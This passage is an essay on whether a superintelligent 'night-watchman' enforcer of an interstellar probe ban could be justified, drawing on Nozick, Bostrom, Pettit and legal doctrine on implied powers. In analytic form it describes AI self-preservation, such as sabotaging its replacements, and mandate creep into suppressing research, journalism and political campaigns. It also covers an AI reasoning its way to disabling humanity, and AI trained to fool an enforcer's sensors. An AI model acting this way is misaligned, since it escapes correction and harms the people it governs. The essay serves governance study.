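Nozick also explains why people might create such a power even if they would all prefer to live without one. Suppose two people each choose between staying out of protective associations and joining one while trying to keep the other person from doing the same. If both join, each gets 5. If only one joins, the joiner gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both stay out, each gets *x*. If *x* is less than 10, joining is better whatever the other person does. If *x* is 7, both end up with 5 when they could have had 7. Here a prisoner's dilemma produces the state, which political theorists often present as the solution to such dilemmas. Two superpowers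 racing to own the enforcer might be in the same position, but the fact that each was acting rationally would not give anyone else a reason to accept the winner.

### Whether launching is risky enough, and who is owed what

Nozick admits that he cannot say how much risk justifies a ban. The natural-rights tradition has trouble setting a threshold of expected harm (the probability of a harm multiplied by its size) above which acts are forbidden. It holds that stealing even a penny violates a right, so it has no minimum size for certain harms from which to derive a threshold for uncertain ones. Probes make the problem harder because the probability of harm may be tiny and the harm enormous, and both numbers are guesses.

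*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (Ćirković 2019) describes the asteroid test, a rule of thumb among risk analysts. A man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest natural risk that people cannot currently avoid. Traditionally that is extinction by an asteroid, at about one chance in 100 million per year. A slow probe that stops after making ten copies might well pass, but one that copies itself without limit might not. Under this test, a licence should depend on the probe's design, and a total ban would be hard to defend.

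It is also unclear whose rights a launch would violate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick still held in his later work that a society may coercively demand only respect for negative rights, which are rights against interference. Nobody owns the other stars, so a probe that claims one takes it from nobody. The closest objection is a condition Nozick adapted from Locke, that taking something unowned must not leave others worse off. For example, nobody may appropriate the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. But Nozick preferred a weak version of the condition, under which losing the chance to claim a thing oneself does not count as being worse off. His view therefore gives little support to the land-grab argument for the probe ban and more to the argument from danger.

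The miners would get no compensation today, because nobody launches interstellar probes and so a ban takes away no normal part of life. If settlement became common and their neighbours all held licences, the miners would be in the position of the epileptic driver, and the people whom the ban made safer would have to compensate them. The compensation owed would grow as licences became more common. Somebody who built a probe only to be paid for not launching it would still get nothing. Nozick compares such people to a neighbour who plans an ugly building solely to sell a promise not to build it.

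The compensation can be protection instead of money. His agency protects the independents from its own clients because it has stopped the independents from punishing those clients. An enforcer might similarly owe the miners protection from licence holders, including some guarantee that the licence holders would not take every star before the miners could go. This would restore part of what the miners lose under the weak condition on property.

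Nozick also valued compensation because it makes restrictions expensive. If the public wants to lock up people who seem dangerous but have done nothing wrong, he suggests, it may have to build them something like a resort. That expense would restrain taxpayers but would do little to restrain an AI that owns its own factories, so those who demand the probe ban should pay for it.

A defender of the ban could try to avoid all this with a principle from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart argued that when people restrain themselves under a fair scheme, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. Everyone would benefit from avoiding a race to the stars, so the miners would owe restraint too. Nozick rejects the principle. Suppose your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. Even if you have enjoyed listening, he denies that you must give up a day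 when your turn comes. The miners could say the same, especially if they would rather have had the race. Their reply is weaker when the benefit is survival, and arguments from necessity become relevant in that case. In a footnote, Nozick says he hopes largely to avoid the question of whether one may violate rights to prevent "catastrophic moral horror".

### The argument from necessity

Bostrom imagines invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which he attributes to luck.

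Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) turns the image into a definition. If technology keeps developing, the hypothesis runs, civilization will at some point gain capabilities that make its own devastation extremely likely, unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
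- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are involved.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom deliberately sets this threshold below extinction. He expects that even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

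Enforcing a rule on people who never agreed to it could be justified if some technology will otherwise devastate civilization and only policing on an unprecedented scale can stop it. Those people would then probably suffer more from being left alone than from enforcement. But the argument depends on both conditions being true. Bostrom regards the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is growing more vulnerable and warns about the dangers of relying too much on governance.

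The hypothesis is also an imperfect fit for an AI that enforces a single rule. Nobody knows what the next black ball will be, so Bostrom's argument supports a general ability to stop any of them, and his surveillance proposals include monitors that everyone would wear. An AI that enforced only the probe ban would do nothing about nuclear bombs that were easy to make. To justify the ban alone, one has to show that probes in particular are a black ball.

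### What unrestricted expansion might do

One reason to think so comes from the economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the cosmic commons* (1998), which models settlers who spread from star to star and cannot travel faster than light. Whatever the settlers want at the start, selection eventually determines which places those at the frontier colonize, how long they stay, how many "seeds" they launch and how fast the seeds fly.

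Suppose, for example, that one kind of colony founds three new colonies in each generation, while another founds two and spends the rest of its resources on music (the numbers are invented). After twenty generations, the first kind outnumbers the second by about 3,300 to one (1.5^20). If the two compete for the same stars, the colonies that make music may have little room left.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of agriculture may have been an example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but there were more of them, and they won the fights over land. Assadi says three things could prevent a repeat: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a defensive advantage large enough for each community to ignore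 its competitors.

Hanson's model also predicts large quiet regions with vast unused resources, which he uses to explain why the sky looks empty. The model therefore does not show that a race would consume everything. Assadi leaves open whether an unchosen future would be bad. Preventing such a future is thus a weaker reason for coercion than preventing a catastrophe.

More alarmingly, Forethought argues that one reckless settlement could destroy all the others, perhaps through vacuum decay or some process that nobody has discovered. Forethought reasons that even if each star system is very unlikely to go wrong, some will because there will be so many. With a billion galaxies and a million inhabited systems in each, a one-in-a-trillion chance per system would still mean that about a thousand go wrong. Whether any of them could do such damage depends on physics. If they could, the probe ban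 would have the kind of justification that Bostrom describes.

But the same arithmetic applies to the enforcers. If each of those systems has its own enforcer, and each enforcer has a one-in-a-trillion chance of turning on its colony, about a thousand colonies will have a tyrant. Saving the rest may justify that, but the advocates of the ban would be making the choice on behalf of the people in those colonies.

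### If defence has the advantage

Settlers would need an enforcer less if they could easily defend themselves. In an online discussion of such races, one commenter put the chance that defence dominates in space at roughly 80%. They reasoned that whoever reaches a star first can protect it with a small fraction of its resources, while an attacker has to send far more across an enormous distance. Ćirković also thinks defenders would have an overwhelming advantage. They could destroy the prize if they were losing, and attackers would have little reason to plunder an occupied star with billions of undefended ones elsewhere.

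The commenter inferred that leaving the most acquisitive settlers alone would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%, assuming that they ruin nothing if defence dominates and everything if it does not. Assadi's method shows how much the risk depends on the chance that defence dominates. Suppose there is a 50% chance of no world government and, in that case, a 60% chance of no strong coordination. If there is then a 20% chance that defence does not dominate, the chance that all three protections are missing is 6%. If there is instead a 50% chance that defence does not dominate, the chance that all three are missing is 15%.

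The 80% is therefore a serious argument against a permanent enforcer, but a weaker one against a temporary ban. The commenter wanted strong safeguards in any world where defence does not dominate, or where people are not yet sure whether it does. Nobody is sure now, and anyone who launches probes before learning the answer cannot call them back.

Defence also does nothing about some of the dangers and makes others worse. If the first to arrive can hold a star forever, the race to get there becomes more intense. Forethought points out that defences would protect a colony full of suffering as well as any other. Defence also can't stop vacuum decay, and the commenter thought there was about a 40% chance that somebody could trigger it. If the two estimates are independent, the chance that defence dominates and nobody can destroy the universe is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%.

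### Whether something milder would do

A good reason for restricting people does not justify every restriction. Courts in many countries ask whether a less restrictive means would serve the same purpose. The Canadian Supreme Court's test in *R v Oakes* (1986) requires a sufficiently important aim, a restriction rationally connected to it, as little impairment of the right as possible, and effects in proportion to the benefit.

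Governments could try milder measures than an enforcer. They could refuse to recognize any claim made by an unlicensed probe, though this would have little effect if the claimant could hold the star anyway. They could also control a few critical facilities. Bostrom suggests something like this for biology, where a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order instead of everyone being able to buy a DNA synthesis machine. Governments might similarly restrict probe construction to a few registered shipyards, if probes can only be built in shipyards.

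Defensive technology is the most attractive alternative, because people who can protect themselves have less reason to control others. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability can close once protection becomes affordable, and enforcement can then no longer be justified as necessary. But defences have to reach a distant star before they can protect it, so this option would probably begin with licensed probes that carry them. Interceptors around the solar system would remove the need to inspect the miners' workshop, but they would get almost no warning of a craft moving at nearly the speed of light.

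To judge whether a milder measure serves the purpose equally well, it is fair to compare it with an enforcer that somebody could build, because every milder measure is inadequate next to one that never fails. Suppose registering shipyards leaves a 3% chance that a dangerous probe escapes, while an enforcer reduces it to 0.1% but has a 5% chance of becoming a tyrant. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, registration is better. These numbers are invented, and the real ones will change as technology does, so somebody would have to repeat the comparison regularly. Even a shipyard register would be hard to justify today, because nobody can build a self-replicating starship.

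### From a ban in space to repression on Earth

The philosopher Émile Torres went further than the probe ban and argued in 2018 that humanity should delay space colonization for as long as possible. According to *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post about the argument, Torres reasons that keeping the peace in space would require a Leviathan, Hobbes's name for a power strong enough to stop everyone from fighting. Nobody could create one on that scale, so nobody could rule out catastrophic war in a colonized universe. Colonies would evolve into different species with different emotions, would be too far apart to share institutions, and might build weapons too powerful for deterrence to work.

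The post gives reasons to doubt this. Isolated colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight over, and a crowded Earth may be more dangerous. The post also warns that people who treat every conceivable catastrophe as a reason to act are the most likely to attack first. Forethought's design challenges a different step in the argument, because a copy of the enforcer in each system would be a Leviathan that needed no contact with the others.

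Ćirković objects that the argument also applies on Earth. If colonies should be forbidden because they would produce diversity, and diversity leads to war, then whatever produces diversity on Earth should be forbidden too. Future people may redesign their minds and bodies without leaving the planet, and they would live much closer to their enemies than colonists would. The argument would therefore justify suppressing them by force. Ćirković finds this repugnant and adds that the worst atrocities in history came from attempts to impose uniformity. He suspects that the same objection may count against every realistic singleton.

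This argument is persuasive against Torres but has less force against the probe ban, which need not rest on any fear of people who are different. Under the limit drawn from Nozick's roulette wheel, one may stop an act that will do harm without any further decision, such as releasing a pandemic or an unlimited replicator, but not a way of life that might later produce an aggressor. Anyone who accepts the probe ban on these grounds must also accept a ban on releasing pandemics, but that ban is hardly repressive.

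The limit is easy to cross, though. If the reason for stopping the miners' probe is that their descendants might someday become cruel, Ćirković's objection applies in full, because so might anyone's descendants on Earth. Forethought's fear of colonies that create vast suffering is partly of this kind. Such a ban would also have to allow settlement at some point because, as Ćirković points out, a species confined to one planet will eventually face a natural disaster it cannot survive.

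### The master who never interferes

Even if probes really are that dangerous, nothing milder would work, and the enforcer only stops illegal launches, the miners could still object to living under it. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), defends an old idea of freedom as the absence of domination. A slave whose kind master never interferes with her still depends on his mood and has every reason to keep him in a good one. Pettit concludes that she is unfree because her master could interfere whenever he chose.

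A narrow mandate does not answer this objection, because domination depends on what the enforcer could do, and the mandate does little to limit that. Bostrom's superintelligence that people would hardly notice is the clearest example of the kind master.

Pettit, however, thinks that laws can interfere with people without dominating them if those people control the laws. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he imagines giving a friend the key to your alcohol cupboard, with instructions to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If you demand a drink tonight and your friend refuses, your friend does not dominate you, because you set the terms and can have the key back tomorrow. Similarly, an enforcer that people had bound to a rule, and could challenge and recall, might stop their launches without dominating them.

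That reply works only if people can contest the enforcer's decisions, which takes more than a complaints office. Pettit's conditions for contesting a decision are a basis for challenging it, a channel for the challenge, and a forum that will hear it properly. The enforcer would have to give the miners its reasons for refusing a launch. The miners, as well as governments, would need a way to object, and somebody other than the enforcer would have to rule on the objection.

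The people entitled to correct the enforcer must also be able to do so without relying on its goodwill. A slave who may petition her master is still a slave, because he can refuse. If the people are weaker than the enforcer, they can recall it only when it lets them, so together they must be stronger than it is (*e* < *c*). The first section reached the same requirement for engineering reasons.

An AI might not be a master if its makers built it to be incapable of wanting anything but its rule. With no will of its own, it would perhaps be more like a mountain range, which constrains people without dominating them. But people would have chosen the constraints it imposes. If the AI cannot change its mind, those who trained it, or who can still edit it, might dominate everyone else. This argument therefore also requires proof that they kept no secret control.

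Finally, each person must have an equal share in the control. The miners would still have no veto and may lose. Under Pettit's test, the losers must be able to regard the result as bad luck instead of the work of a hostile will. They could hardly do so if every licence went to citizens of the founding powers. In the 2025 night-watchman design, only the major powers, acting by consensus, can stop the AI or change its aims. By Pettit's standard, the AI would dominate the miners even if it granted them every licence they asked for.

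## Writing a mandate that stays narrow

Even if the probe ban passed all these tests, somebody would still have to write down what the enforcer may do. Lawyers try to limit a powerful body by listing its powers and denying it all others. The European Union calls this the principle of conferral. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (*Title I Common Provisions*), the Union may act only within the powers its member states have conferred on it, and only to attain the objectives in the treaties. The states keep all other powers.

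An enforcer with a narrow mandate may do only what the mandate lists, whereas ordinary people may do anything the law does not forbid. The difference matters most for things the drafters failed to foresee. If the mandate lists only prohibitions, the enforcer may do any harmful thing the drafters forgot to include. But an enforcer permitted only to inspect shipyards and disable launchers, for example, may not ration rocket fuel, even if the drafters never thought about fuel.

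### How lists of powers grow

No list of powers can include every act that a task requires. An official who may inspect a shipyard can presumably also travel there and hire an interpreter. Lawyers call these implied powers, and a body with listed powers stays narrow only if judges interpret the implied ones strictly.

The US Supreme Court interpreted Congress's listed powers broadly in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). The Constitution lists what Congress may do, such as collect taxes and raise armies, and adds that it may pass all laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out those powers. The list does not mention banks, but Congress created a national bank, and Maryland taxed it. Maryland argued that "necessary" covered only measures Congress could not do without. Street Law's *McCulloch v. Maryland / Excerpts from the Unanimous Opinion* (2020) reprints Chief Justice John Marshall's reasons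 for disagreeing. He wrote that a constitution "intended to endure for ages to come" cannot prescribe the means of meeting crises that its framers could foresee only dimly. If the end is legitimate and within the Constitution's scope, Congress may use any appropriate means that are plainly adapted to it, unless the Constitution prohibits them.

Marshall's test would put few limits on an enforcer. Stopping illegal launches is a legitimate end, and rationing fuel, licensing engineers and closing asteroid mines are all plainly adapted to it. Marshall warned that the Court would strike down laws that used a listed power as a pretext for something else, but that would not restrain an enforcer whose only goal really is to stop probes.

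The International Court of Justice reasoned in a similar way in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). After a UN mediator was murdered in Jerusalem in 1948, the General Assembly asked the court whether the UN could claim compensation from a state for harm to its staff. The Charter does not mention such claims, but the judges found that the UN had this power "by necessary implication". They reasoned that the UN must send staff to dangerous places, and that staff can do their work properly only if they are sure of protection. Staff who had to rely on their own governments for protection would lose their independence, so the UN must be able to claim on their behalf. The judges also held that the UN's rights depend partly on functions "developed in practice", which means that an organization can gain powers by exercising them.

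Hackworth (1949), in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth*, objected that "Powers not expressed cannot freely be implied." He would imply a power only where the UN needed it to exercise one that the states had expressly granted. He saw no need for the UN to bring a claim for an injured employee, because the employee's own government could still do so, and the states could agree to let the UN do it if they wanted. Despite this strict test, Hackworth accepted that the UN could claim for damage to itself, partly because of its "inherent right of self-preservation".

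The UN Security Council's powers have grown through interpretation of one phrase, "threat to the peace". Once the Council finds such a threat, it may impose binding measures. In 1993 it used this power to create a criminal court for the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY. One of the first defendants, Duško Tadić, argued that the Council had no right to create the court, and in 1995 the ICTY's own appeal judges had to decide whether it was lawful.

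The judges ruled that it was. They held that a threat to the peace is more a political concept than a legal one. It can include a civil war, because the Council had treated the conflicts in the Congo, Liberia and Somalia as threats to the peace and UN members had accepted this. The Charter's list of non-military measures mentions trade embargoes, cutting transport and communications, and breaking off diplomatic relations, but not courts. The judges read the list as a set of examples and held that the article rules out only the use of force. Their reading turned a short list of sanctions into permission for a very wide range of measures. They insisted that the Council was still bound by the Charter's purposes and principles, but conceded that the wider its discretion, the less a court could review.

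In 2014 the Council went further and called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to "international peace and security", according to *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations*, a note from the American Society of International Law. *The UN Security Council Takes up Ebola* (2014), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, explains that this time the Council limited itself to the Charter's chapter on settling disputes peacefully instead of using the one on enforcement, apparently because Russia had concerns. The wording also matters, because a threat to international peace and security is distinct from the "threat to the peace" that opens the way to enforcement, according to Pobjie's *COVID-19 and the Scope of the UN Security Council's Mandate* (2021).

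This is *scope creep*, the gradual growth of a body's activity beyond the rule it was created to uphold. Each step had arguments in its favor, and many people would defend all of them. Politics slowed the process, because any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution. An enforcer that interprets its own mandate faces no veto, and it might take the same steps in an afternoon rather than half a century.

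The EU also has implied powers. Its Court of Justice held, for example, that where the EU may make internal rules, it may also negotiate international agreements. But the EU has a more orderly way to add powers when its treaties set an objective without granting the power to reach it. According to EUR-Lex's *Implied powers*, the European Commission proposes a measure and alerts the national parliaments, the European Parliament must consent, and the member governments must agree unanimously. They may not use this procedure for foreign and security policy, or to harmonize national laws where the treaties rule out harmonization.

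A mandate could copy this by requiring an enforcer that found a gap to ask for a new power instead of inferring one. It could also name subjects, such as speech, on which nobody may grant new powers this way. Asking would cause delays, which are hard to accept when the gap concerns an attack on the enforcer itself.

### Two powers that follow from almost any rule

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* explicitly gives its AI two duties that are not specific to peace: preventing rival superintelligences and preserving its own integrity. The probe ban needs both, as would a ban on whaling or almost any other rule. Leaving these duties out of the text therefore does not remove them. An enforcer that reasoned like the judges in the UN case would find both by necessary implication, and even Hackworth's approach might give it the duty to preserve its own integrity.

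Each of these powers also implies others. The night watchman needs resources to keep improving itself, and the essay suggests that it might earn them by participating ethically in the world economy. An AI meant only to keep the peace would then also be a very large business, and it would police its own competitors.

An AI may need to block rivals even if it has no wish to survive. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) considers an AI whose principles tell it to shut itself down. It might first sabotage any comparable system that people could build to replace it, since the replacement might do what the AI had refused to do.

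The mandate could also extend to speech. One reader of the night-watchman essay worried that a superintelligence under American or Chinese control might try to disrupt the other country's culture. The reader wrote that the watchman could prevent this, but that telling legitimate from illegitimate influence is harder than recognizing an invasion, and that a small mistake might have permanent effects.

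### Three drafts of the probe ban

The effect of the two clauses is easiest to see in a text. Here are three invented versions of the ban:

- *Bare draft:* Nobody may launch a self-replicating probe out of the solar system without a licence. The enforcer may inspect shipyards and disable any launcher that is about to break this rule. It has no other powers, express or implied.
- *Broad draft:* The same rule and the same two powers, without the last sentence. The enforcer shall also prevent the creation of any AI that could defeat it, and shall preserve its own integrity.
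- *Closed draft:* The bare draft, with these exceptions. The enforcer may block an attack on its listed equipment while the attack is under way. It shall report any AI project that could defeat it, but may not act against the project. Research, publication, political activity and removal by the agreed procedure never count as attacks.

Suppose the mining cooperative wants to launch without a licence and pays a company to train an AI that can feed false images to the enforcer's sensors. Under the bare draft, the enforcer may notice the training run but has no power to stop it or defend its sensors. On launch day the false images show an empty dock, so the enforcer doesn't stop the launch. The bare draft therefore works only if somebody else protects the enforcer.

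Under the broad draft's two routine-sounding clauses, the enforcer stops the training run, as most supporters of the ban would want. It then has the same reason to control the factory that could make chips for another run. If a mathematician discovers how to train the same AI with a tenth of the computation, the enforcer has a reason to suppress the paper, because publishing it would let ten times as many people build a rival. A journalist who reveals a blind spot in the enforcer's sensors threatens its integrity, and so does a political party that campaigns to retire it. The night-watchman essay exempts removal through procedures agreed in advance, but exempting the final vote doesn't clearly protect the campaign before it, or the engineers who prepare a successor in case the party wins.

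The closed draft protects the mathematician, the journalist and the party. It also leaves human institutions with the power to stop rival AIs, perhaps under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted. The enforcer would then have no power to keep everyone else weak, which helps those who may later have to correct it.

But the closed draft lets the enforcer respond only once an attack has begun, which may be useless against a hostile AI that could defeat it within seconds. The draft is safe only if governments can police AI development well enough to prevent such an AI, and governments that could do that would already have done much of the enforcer's work. The closed draft may still be the better choice, because chips may be much easier to control than probe workshops. Humans might manage the chips themselves and need a machine only to watch for probes.

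### Stating the rule as a formula

If a mandate's wording can be stretched, one might try to define the mandate mathematically. Dalrymple, who outlined the night-watchman singleton, hoped that a safe AI would not need to understand all of human ethics. He called this the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* (*deontic* means concerned with duties and prohibitions). It says that some features of the world's possible futures, each understandable to humans and scored at zero or below, meet two conditions: humanity very probably survives if all the scores stay near zero, and technology that science can reach could feasibly bring them to zero.

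An analogy with concerts makes the hope more plausible. Protecting an audience takes much less knowledge than pleasing it. A person who knows nothing about music can still be sure that a concert will not damage anyone's hearing if the sound stays below 80 decibels.

For the probe ban, one score might be minus the number of unlicensed probes that leave the solar system. That would be easy to understand, but a perfect score would not ensure survival, since a pandemic could still kill everyone. Dalrymple needed a more general measure, so he chose *boundaries*. He hoped to define them with Markov blankets, a statistical term for the layer through which a system and its surroundings affect each other, such as a cell's membrane. Violence and pandemics cross a person's boundary from outside, so an AI that protected boundaries would prevent them, but it would probably not cure cancer, which grows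 inside the boundary.

The night watchman would then maximize a single number. For each citizen *i*, let *b* be the boundary score, which is zero if nobody has violated the citizen's boundaries and negative otherwise. Let *r* be a similar score for how far the citizen falls short of a baseline share of natural resources. On the most natural reading, the watchman's utility is the lowest of all these scores:

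*U* = min over all citizens *i* of min(*b*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ)

Taking the minimum makes the watchman focus on whoever is worst off. If it added up the scores instead, it would inflict a violation of 5 on one person to spare six others a violation of 1 each. Taking the minimum rules out that trade but allows others that are just as troubling. Suppose three citizens have scores of 0, −1 and −5, and the watchman can change them to −4, −1 and −4. The change counts as an improvement under the formula because the lowest score rises from −5 to −4, even though the total violation rises from 6 to 9 and the first citizen, who had suffered no violation, now suffers a serious one.

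The problem is worse if the watchman can do nothing for the third citizen. The lowest score then can't rise above −5, so the formula rates leaving the other two alone the same as reducing them to −5 as well. One irreparable violation would leave everyone else without protection until their scores fell below that level. A better formula could use the other scores to break ties, but someone would have to notice the flaw before the watchman acted on it.

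The resource score also gives the watchman, which was meant only to keep people safe, a role in economic policy. If a drought leaves one citizen further below the baseline than any boundary violation leaves anyone else, the watchman's first task is to find that person water, perhaps by taking it from somebody else.

One objection in the forum discussion *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* is that no finite list of duties would ensure survival. Dalrymple hoped only to find features that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody found a better solution. An enforcer that lasted for centuries would depend on them far more. In March 2024 Dalrymple, writing as davidad, added a note to *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, the 2022 draft of his wider plan, saying that his later programme, Safeguarded AI, had made it largely outdated.

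### Minimizing violations and not committing them

The example with three citizens assumes that the goal is to minimize violations, no matter who commits them. In a passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* reprinted as *Side constraints*, Nozick argued that a right can instead limit what one may do in pursuit of any goal. Suppose a mob will burn down a neighbourhood unless the police punish an innocent man. Officers who want to minimize violations would punish him, while officers who treat his right as a side constraint would have to stop the mob some other way. An enforcer under a side constraint could not impose the −4 on the first citizen, even to help the third.

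Nozick's "ultraminimal" state, like his dominant agency, protects only those who pay. He asked how anyone who cares so much about rights could leave the others unprotected. This is inconsistent if the aim is to minimize rights violations, but consistent if rights are limits on the state's own conduct. Similarly, if an enforcer with one rule has to minimize violations everywhere, it has no principled reason to leave murders to the national police. Its mandate can stay narrow only if it is allowed to tolerate wrongs that it could prevent.

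However, side constraints alone would not produce an enforcer. An AI that never launched an unlicensed probe would comply with its constraint even if it let the miners launch theirs. The mandate has to combine a goal, stopping illegal launches, with limits on the means. D'Alessandro gives several reasons to think this combination is harder to achieve than it looks.

An absolute prohibition is hard to interpret when outcomes are uncertain. If the enforcer may never do anything that has any chance of killing someone, it can do almost nothing, because almost every act carries some risk. If the drafters set a threshold instead, it will be arbitrary, and the risks it permits can add up. Suppose they permit any inspection with less than a 0.1% chance of killing a person. An enforcer that carried out 20,000 inspections, each with a 0.09% chance, would obey the rule every time and kill about 18 people.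 A threshold also gives no guidance when every option exceeds it. D'Alessandro gives the example of an AI forced to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction, where it is crucial that the AI choose the thousand deaths. Philosophers have proposed more sophisticated theories, but he finds that none has won wide acceptance.

A constraint can also fail if the enforcer weighs present violations against future ones. Some philosophers think that a person should violate a few rights now to avoid violating many more later. By this reasoning, an enforcer could seize one factory today to avoid having to seize ten next year. The mandate would have to apply the constraint to each act separately, so that the enforcer could not justify a violation today by the later ones it would avoid committing.

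D'Alessandro's most alarming argument starts from the respectable principle that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Whoever creates a person helps to cause all the pains of that person's life, so having children is wrong unless the benefits are dramatically greater than the pains. Most people who accept the principle would sooner doubt the argument than stop having children, but D'Alessandro thinks nobody can count on common sense or social pressure to restrain an AI in the same way. He imagines that such an AI expects people to use it to colonize the galaxy, which might bring 10^23 or even 10^38 people into existence. If its goal is to minimize the wrongs it will commit, it would readily disable the 10^10 people alive today. If it must not commit any wrong along the way, it might try to persuade a few powerful leaders to end reproduction.

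An enforcer with only the probe ban would be less exposed to this argument, because the ban contains no general duty against harm. But the drafters would create such a duty if they added a side constraint against harming people. Every licence helps somebody settle another star, so an enforcer that took the duty literally might never grant one. Forbidding specific acts, such as injuring anyone aboard a ship, would be safer than forbidding harm.

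D'Alessandro thinks libertarian theories like Nozick's may avoid some of these problems, since creating a child does not obviously violate anyone's self-ownership. But it is hard to find a principle in these theories that would stop a hobbyist from engineering a virus in a garage, and stopping such people is one of the main reasons for wanting a night watchman. He still sees a point in moral training, but argues that safety should come first when the two conflict and the stakes are catastrophic, partly because people can usually reverse a safety measure but not an extinction.

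### Words that people will fight over

Even a mandate with the right structure has to use words whose meaning is disputed. Beijing regards Taiwan as a province of China and would call an attack on it an internal matter. If the night watchman's mandate forbids one "country" to invade another, the enforcer has to decide Taiwan's status, possibly while the ships are crossing the strait. An explicit exception for Taiwan, which the essay calls sad but perhaps necessary, would settle the matter in advance. But the drafters would then have to say whether it covers a blockade and whether it still applies if the invaders begin killing civilians. The probe ban has a milder version of the same problem, because someone must decide which government's licence counts for a launch from Taiwan.

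Genocide within a state raises a different difficulty, because many killings fall between it and the one-off murders that the watchman leaves to the police. The 1948 Genocide Convention defines the crime by an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Under that definition, the enforcer would have to judge what a government intends, and it could not stop the massacre of a political party. The drafters could instead set a threshold, say 10,000 deaths, but then the enforcer could not act until the death toll approached it. Either way, the enforcer would need to watch how governments treat their own citizens, so a mandate to keep the peace between states would extend to the internal affairs of every state.

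Torture is even harder to define. The UN's Convention against Torture requires "severe" pain or suffering, and nobody has a scale for severity. If future minds run on computers, it may be unclear whether they suffer at all. In its plan for space, the AI Futures Project proposes banning slavery and torture everywhere, and admits that an advanced AI might have to think hard to work out the exact bounds. Using an AI may well be the best way to find them, but if the same AI also enforces the ban, it decides how far its own power extends.

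### Precise rules and loose standards

Drafters can reduce these disputes by being precise. A speed limit of 100 kilometres per hour is a rule, whereas an instruction to drive carefully is a standard. People know in advance what a rule allows, and the police have little to decide when they enforce it. A standard covers situations that nobody foresaw, but people learn what it means only when somebody applies it to them.

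Clever people often find ways around rules. Suppose the ban defines a self-replicating probe as a craft that can build a complete copy of itself from raw materials. The miners could design a probe that makes every part except one tiny chip, and load it with a million spare chips. This probe would fall outside the definition, yet it could give rise to a million more. A standard that covered "any machine that might spread dangerously" would include it, but would also include many harmless machines if the enforcer was cautious, as it has good reason to be.

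Loopholes can do more harm here than on the road because nobody can call a probe back, which is an argument for standards. But a standard gives discretion to an AI that nobody can easily overrule, and a mandate that expands without limit may be as hard to reverse as a launch. Whether the drafters choose a rule or a standard, they also need to say who settles doubtful cases. The essay suggests a panel of humans, AIs, or humans with AI assistants.

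Criminal law offers a compromise. Judges may excuse someone who has technically broken the law, but they are not supposed to invent crimes to punish someone who has not. The enforcer could likewise have discretion to excuse a launch that technically breaks the rule, but not to block one that the rule allows. It would report any loopholes it found, and people would close them through a procedure like the EU's. Because the enforcer could use this discretion to favour its friends, it would have to give its reasons in public.

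Sometimes a broader rule is better because it leaves less to interpret. The hardest term to interpret in the probe ban is "self-replicating". The drafters could leave it out and ban sending any craft out of the solar system without a licence. Only five working probes have set off on such a course in more than sixty years of spaceflight, so the rule would add little paperwork for now. Inspectors could check a craft's speed and direction without guessing what it might build when it arrived. The enforcer would still have to watch for ships that declared a destination inside the solar system, such as Neptune, and then continued past it.

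## Limits on what the enforcer may watch and remember

An enforcer that only checked the speed and direction of departing craft, as in the simplest version of the probe ban, would hardly need to watch people. Whether those checks are enough depends on how fast a probe can leave. Accelerating a one-tonne probe to half the speed of light takes at least 1.4 × 10^19 joules, more than humanity now uses in a week, and the equipment would be hard to hide. A probe as slow as Voyager 1, which is leaving the solar system at 17 kilometres per second, needs about a hundred million times less energy and might start from a small workshop. But it would take more than 70,000 years to reach the nearest star, so the enforcer could catch it after launch. Watching power plants, launchers and large factories may therefore be enough to enforce the probe ban.

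A ban on engineered pandemics would require much more surveillance, because somebody might make a pathogen in one room with equipment that thousands of hospitals and universities own. Bostrom thinks the feasibility of surveillance depends on how long it takes to put a technology to destructive use, how observable the preparations are, and whether anyone can tell them apart from activities nobody wants to forbid. By these standards, fast probes are easy to police and pathogens are hard. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* guesses that catching bioterrorists is trickier than spotting an invasion, but not that hard. The essay gives no method for catching them, and the best-known sketch of a system that might do so is extremely intrusive.

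### The freedom tag

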